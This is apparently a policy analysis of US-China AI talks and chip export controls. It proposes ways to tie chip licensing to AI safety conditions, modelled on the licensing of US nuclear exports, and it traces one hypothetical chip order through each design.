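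### Talks that leave the chips out

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI without linking the talks to chip supply. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the exchange the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

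Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. According to L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), they agreed in principle in New York to coordinate, and planned to meet again during the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their agenda was safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models, and a direct line for AI emergencies. The September announcement had already promised an incident channel, so listing a direct line again suggests the channel was not yet working. By mid-November the talks had produced little tangible.

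Chip controls were not on that agenda, although the November 2026 rule took effect on the day of the summit. The L.A. Times describes the rule as a signal that Washington was serious about Chinese evasion. GZERO Media thinks officials wrote it to tighten weak controls without antagonising Beijing too much. Neither outlet reports an American offer to relax the rule if Chinese developers accepted safety tests.

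China is evidently willing to talk about AI safety while the controls are in force, so critics were wrong to predict that it would refuse outright. But the talks are little evidence that the controls provide leverage, because nobody has yet tried to trade them for a safety commitment.

### What a bargain would have to offer

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

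Their premise that China will not accept second place for good is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan. If they are right, China will not agree to limit how fast it develops AI while Washington keeps its chip controls in place indefinitely. It might still sign the narrow agreements, since a ban on AI help with biological weapons would not weaken either side's position. But Amodei wants the controls to protect a lead, and a broader bargain would require the United States to give up some of it.

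For chips, the bargain would be that both countries slow down and China gets more computing power than it otherwise would. Rhodium's figures give a rough idea of how much more. In 2030, a China with weak production could more than triple its computing power, from 6 to 20 on the scale in the table, if the United States moved from strict enforcement to the transactional policy. A China with strong production would gain about two-thirds, from 20 to 33. The offer therefore loses much of its appeal if Chinese factories do well, even though the United States would be giving up a similar amount of computing power in both cases.

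Under a cap on training like the one in the MIRI draft, Chinese companies could use the extra chips mainly to run existing models for more customers. China's leaders might care less about the chips than about being assured that American companies had stopped too, but neither side could rely on the other's word. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

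Washington could deliver its side of a deal in stages. When Trump approved H200 exports to China, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the administration limit the numbers and use each shipment as leverage, as it had done in the Middle East by announcing a large deal and then exporting the chips slowly. Rented computing suits this approach even better than sales, because a cloud provider can close an account the same day China breaks the deal, while chips already in China would stay there and remain useful for several years.

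If China refused to join a global regime, complete denial of chips would leave Washington with nothing to withhold. Today it could still cut off the chips China rents abroad. Rhodium estimates that losing those, along with smuggled chips and H200s, would halve China's computing power in 2027.

But Beijing can retaliate. According to GZERO Media, China's response to Trump's 2025 trade war was massive and effective, and he backed down. China's strongest weapon was its near-monopoly on processing rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other machines. Chinese leaders may also decide it is best to keep talking while their chip factories expand. The American threat is probably strongest in the next two or three years, so a long negotiation would favour China unless its chipmakers made less progress than it expected.

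### Can Washington promise relief?

Beijing would also have to believe that complying would bring relief, but it has recently seen controls loosened for other reasons. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after first demanding 20 per cent. China made no safety commitment in return, either then or when the administration allowed H200 sales in December. Its officials may reasonably expect to get more chips by waiting for a president who wants the money than by letting inspectors into their data centres.

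The three chip-control bills now close to passage in Congress would make American threats more believable, because a president could not drop the restrictions on a whim. But the bills would also make it harder for him to lift the restrictions as part of a deal. If China must face them whether or not it slows down, they give it no reason to slow down. GZERO Media expects the new Democratic majorities and the China hawks in the administration to press for a firmer line, and the debate to continue into the 2028 election.

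Chinese negotiators would have Iran's experience in mind. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The deal was an executive commitment that the next president could abandon. A treaty would be harder to leave but would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

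China is better placed than Iran was to hold the United States to a promise, because it can answer a broken one with its own restrictions. The United States and China have already made a deal to suspend restrictions on each other. Under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025, the United States suspended for one year a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths for the same period.

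The Busan exchange had nothing to do with AI safety, and it shows that Washington is willing to bargain with security controls. A pacing deal could work the same way, giving China a year of extra computing power for each year in which inspectors found no breach. But Chinese companies would hesitate to build a business on supply that might end in twelve months, and their government would have good reason to keep paying for domestic chip factories.

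## How could one system be organised to serve both aims?

A deal that gave China a year's supply of chips for each year without a breach would need officials with the power to release the chips, inspectors to report breaches, and a law that also bound American developers. Of these, BIS has only the power to release chips. Congress could create one agency to license both chip exports and large clusters in the United States. It could instead keep separate security and safety authorities, each with its own rules, and have them share a chip register. Under a third option, staged relief, Washington would keep its security controls on a country until that country accepted safety conditions, then ease them step by step.

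American nuclear law contains a working version of the single agency and parts of the other two.

### How the United States licenses nuclear exports

The Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. During the 1960s, critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even supporters of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law splitting the commission on 11 October 1974, and its successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, while research and development went to a separate body that later joined the Department of Energy.

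The NRC licenses domestic reactors and exports of reactors and nuclear fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 wrote conditions into those export licences. Under the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports* (2023), IAEA safeguards must cover whatever the buyer receives, and the buyer must guard it adequately and may not use it for nuclear explosives. The buyer needs American consent before passing the material to another country or reprocessing used fuel. The same conditions apply to anything the buyer makes with sensitive American technology.

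The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code and in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance or denial of licenses*, gives the security departments and the NRC separate decisions:

1. The exporter applies to the NRC. The State Department gathers the views of the Departments of Energy, Defense and Commerce.
2. Normally within 60 days, the State Department sends the NRC the "executive branch judgment" on whether the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". If the judgment does not recommend approval, the NRC must refuse the licence.
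3. If the judgment is favourable, the NRC decides for itself whether the buyer's assurances and the other evidence satisfy the legal conditions.
4. If the NRC cannot reach that finding, it publishes its reasons, with any dissents, and sends the application to the president.
5. The president may authorise the export if withholding it would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Congress then has 60 days to object.

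President Carter used this power in April 1978, weeks after the Act took effect, and again in June 1980, both times to send nuclear fuel to India. The commissioners had unanimously declined to approve the 1980 exports. The House voted to block them, but the Senate narrowly sided with Carter.

The security departments can therefore stop an export that the NRC would have approved. If the president wants an export that the NRC opposes, the NRC can only make him overrule it in public. BIS could not do even that with the H200 sales, where it wrote the terms for a decision the president had already announced.

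The 1978 Act does not require the buyer to show that it will run its reactor safely. The NRC both licenses reactor exports and regulates American reactors, but its test for exports is about weapons. It applies its detailed accident standards to American reactors and leaves foreign ones mostly to foreign regulators. An AI agency built on the same plan would have to add a safety condition to its export rules.

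### One order, four buyers

Suppose a developer in Texas, a German cloud firm, a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers, and a developer in China each order 20,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At 36,000 TPP per chip, each order comes to 720 million aggregate TPP, or 60 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. At 35 per cent utilisation, the chips in one order could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 74 days.

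| Buyer | Who needs permission now | On what condition | Who checks | What refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texan developer | Nobody | None before delivery | State officials, through reports on its largest models | Does not arise |
| German cloud firm | Its supplier, if the supplier knows that restricted companies will get more than 12 million TPP | Case-by-case review of those customers | The supplier, then BIS | No chips for that data centre |
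| Malaysian data centre | Its supplier, whoever the customers are | Case-by-case review of diversion risk and Chinese customers | BIS and other departments | No chips |
| Chinese developer | Its supplier | Presumption of denial | BIS and other departments | No B300s, though it may seek weaker chips |

The German firm can probably get its chips without a licence if it explains how it checks its customers. Its supplier must warn the firm that it would need BIS's authorisation to serve restricted companies above the limit later, as National Law Review notes.

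About 333 B300s, less than 2 per cent of the Malaysian data centre's order, reach the limit of 12 million TPP. Renting that many to Chinese companies would trigger the data-centre control, in addition to the licence already required to export the chips to Malaysia.

Instead of B300s, the Chinese developer could apply for 20,000 H200s, which would take about five and a half months to complete the same training run. But Pillsbury points out that the easier review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan would have to go there first.

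Nobody in the table has to test a model before receiving chips. The Texan developer faces the fewest questions, even though it could start a training run above California's threshold the week its chips arrive.

### One agency for exports and domestic users

Congress could create a compute commission modelled on the NRC and move chip licensing there from BIS. The commission would also license domestic clusters above, say, 590 million aggregate TPP, which is enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. All four orders exceed that size. Every licence holder would have to secure its chips, declare its training runs and let outsiders test the largest models. For exports, the State Department would also provide the executive branch's judgment, as it does for reactors.

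| Buyer | Who would need permission | On what condition | Who would check | What refusal would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texan developer | The developer | Secure chips, declared runs, outside tests | The commission | It could not operate the full cluster |
| German cloud firm | Its supplier | The same duties for tenants that train large models; a favourable security judgment | EU regulators, whose findings the commission accepts; the State Department | No chips until the firm or its regulator fixes the fault |
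| Malaysian data centre | Its supplier | The same, with limits on Chinese tenants | The commission, Malaysian officials and the State Department | No chips |
| Chinese developer | Its supplier | The same, but a favourable security judgment is unlikely | The State Department | No chips, even with a clean safety record |

The Texan developer would lose its exemption, and the German firm could no longer complain that only foreigners faced conditions. The commission could not evaluate every model trained in Frankfurt, so it would have to decide whether European regulators' work was good enough to rely on. The NRC makes a comparable judgment when it relies on IAEA inspections of exported fuel.

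This design would require the most new legislation. Congress would have to move chip licensing out of the Commerce Department and let the commission publish its reasons. It would also have to create authority to regulate domestic clusters, since export law covers only transfers to foreigners. The politics would be harder than in 1974, when Congress had a second motive for breaking up the old commission. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presented the bill partly as a way to manage federal programmes more efficiently.

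Delay would also be a practical problem. On the nuclear timetable, the executive branch has up to 60 days to give its judgment, and the president may step in only if the NRC is still undecided 120 days later. A chip buyer on that schedule could wait six months for hardware that a newer generation will soon surpass.

The design would most likely fail through the security veto. The commission would have to refuse any export that the State Department opposed, so a Malaysian or Chinese applicant could pass every safety test and still get nothing. Applicants would then stop paying for the tests. The NRC must publish its reasons when its own findings block an export, but not when the security judgment does. A compute commission should publish its safety finding in both cases. Outsiders could then count the refusals made despite good safety findings, and a rising count would show that foreign policy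 was deciding the safety cases.

At home, the greater danger would be capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Separating promotion from regulation would remove one cause, but the commission would still supervise only a few very large developers, which employ most of the specialists it would want to hire. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, so the commission would not be safe from White House pressure either. Capture would show up in how the commission granted waivers. If the Texan developer got extra time to fix the same fault that kept German chips in a warehouse, foreign buyers would have good reason to see the licences as trade protection.

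### Two authorities and one register

Splitting the work would be less ambitious, and nuclear export licensing is already partly split. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, the NRC licenses reactors and nuclear material, while the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods such as maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in uranium centrifuges. Each agency keeps its own list under its own law.

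BIS would remain the security authority for chips, and its rules would still target restricted countries. A safety authority, perhaps CAISI with legal powers, would supervise large training runs regardless of who carried them out. Both would use the same register of large clusters and the results of location checks. Some of the register's first entries could come from the monthly reports that suppliers now send BIS about American companies' chips in five countries.

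| Buyer | Who would need permission | On what condition | Who would check | What refusal would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texan developer | The developer, before a run above 10^26 operations | A registered cluster, a risk assessment and outside tests | The safety authority | It keeps the chips but may not start the run |
| German cloud firm | Its supplier, if Chinese use exceeds the BIS limit | Customer checks; EU law covers tenants' models | BIS for customers; EU regulators for models | No new chips, or no large run, depending on who refuses |
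| Malaysian data centre | Its supplier | A BIS licence that requires registration and location checks | BIS, with Malaysian officials | No chips |
| Chinese developer | Its supplier | Presumption of denial, as now | BIS | No chips; safety tests make no difference |

In this system, the safety authority could refuse the Texan developer one dangerous run without taking its hardware, so the company could keep serving customers and training smaller models while it fixed the problem.

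Congress would need to require registration of domestic clusters, give officials the power to delay the largest training runs, and set confidentiality rules for the shared data. Most of the 2018 Act could stay as it is. The register would still miss German firms with no restricted customers, because they need no BIS licence to which officials could attach a duty to register. Washington would have to ask the EU to keep its own register and exchange entries.

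Keeping the rules apart would protect safety work from disputes over China. If the government suspended Entity List additions before a summit, the safety authority could keep testing models. But a foreign developer could not gain access to chips by behaving well, so this design would do little to bring China into a global regime.

Its most likely failure is a leak between the two sets of data. Suppose the German firm tells the safety authority that a tenant, a start-up in Singapore, is training a large model for a client in Beijing. The safety authority needs to know who is responsible for the model. But if BIS saw the report, it could count the tenant towards its limit and require a licence for the firm's next order. The firm would then have a strong reason to report less next time.

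Information could also leak the other way. If BIS suspects the start-up because of an intelligence source, an entry in a shared file could expose that source to everyone with access. The register should therefore hold facts about hardware and ownership, while safety reports and export investigations stay in separate files. Congress could bar BIS from using a developer's safety report as evidence in an export case, unless the report revealed a deliberate diversion.

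An export penalty based on something a company had told the safety authority would be the first sign of a leak. After that, voluntary reports of near misses would fall, and data centres would declare fewer tenants even as their chips and power use grew.

### Controls that ease in stages

Neither of those designs gives the Chinese developer a reliable way to get chips by meeting safety conditions. Staged relief is meant to provide one at the level of the state. China would have to accept inspections and limits before its companies gained anything, and the United States would have to bind the Texan developer through one of the other two designs.

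The 1978 Act again has provisions that a combined system could use. The U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* gave countries 18 to 24 months to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards before the United States cut off nuclear exports. It also lists conduct that ends exports, such as testing a nuclear device or seriously violating a safeguards agreement. When the State Department reviews an export application, it may consider whether approval would encourage the buyer's country to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear law therefore has published conditions for getting and losing supplies, but no steps in between.

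BIS already has steps downward for chips. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau warns countries that tolerate evasion that it may impose new licence requirements or lower their status in the control system. Staged relief would need equally explicit steps upward. For the Chinese order, they might run as follows:

- After China registered its large clusters and accepted location checks, the developer could rent 2,000 B300s in Malaysia. Those chips would need two years to reach 10^26 operations.
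- After a year without a breach, and once inspectors could test China's largest models, it could rent the full 20,000.
- After a second clean year, it could buy 20,000 chips and install them in China.

Controls on chipmaking machines would stay throughout, as in the MIRI draft treaty.

| Buyer | Who would need permission | On what condition | Who would check | What refusal would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
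| Texan developer | The developer | The United States applies the agreed limits at home | An American regulator, with joint inspectors | No run above the limit |
| German cloud firm | Nobody, once the EU accepts the conditions | EU rules cover its tenants | EU regulators, audited by joint inspectors | Not applicable unless the EU withdraws; then American licensing |
| Malaysian data centre | Nobody for most customers, once Malaysia accepts; its Chinese tenants up to China's current limit | Malaysia enforces the conditions and China keeps to them | Malaysian officials, location checks, joint inspectors | The centre closes Chinese accounts and gets no new chips |
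| Chinese developer | Its supplier, up to a limit that rises in stages | China accepts inspection and has no unresolved breach | Joint inspectors | China goes back a stage |

Chip deliveries would be the hardest part to reverse. U.S. law addresses this problem in nuclear cooperation agreements by requiring a guarantee that safeguards on supplied material will continue even if the agreement ends. A chip agreement could include the same promise. If China broke that promise, location checks would show the breach but could not bring the chips back.

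The president would need authority from Congress to lift restrictions as each stage began. The AI Overwatch Act, if it passes with its reported ban on the most advanced chips, would block the final stage for at least 18 months. Congress could amend the act to permit sales once inspectors had certified the earlier stages. Congress would also have to approve joint inspections of American data centres, which China would surely demand in return.

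Staged relief is most likely to fail because a president withdraws it for political reasons. A new president could restore the controls because of a trade dispute, a crisis over Taiwan or an election promise, and Chinese developers would lose supplies even though inspectors had found nothing wrong. Congress could make that harder by reversing the default in the nuclear law, so that relief would continue unless inspectors reported a breach or the president publicly explained to Congress why national security required suspending it without one. A president could still use that second exception for political reasons.

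Conversely, an administration might excuse a Chinese breach if relief had become valuable to Nvidia and to the Treasury, which would collect a share of sales under terms like those for the H200. The 1978 Act lets a president continue nuclear exports after a violation if stopping them would harm non-proliferation or security, and in 2006 Congress let the president waive key parts of the Act for India.

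Malaysia's experience shows how uncertain the rewards for cooperation can be. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. A former BIS official thought this could persuade Washington to spare Malaysia from the next US chip rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). Sixteen months later, BIS put Malaysia on its list of five high-risk destinations. Washington had not promised an exemption, and BIS may have had good evidence that smuggling continued. Still, governments that tighten their rules in the hope of relief from US controls will want written terms.

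Signs of trouble with staged relief would appear before any formal suspension. Officials might leave a stage incomplete for months after a clean inspection report, or add a condition unrelated to safety, such as a payment or an investment in American factories. Chinese companies would probably notice first and move their orders to Huawei.
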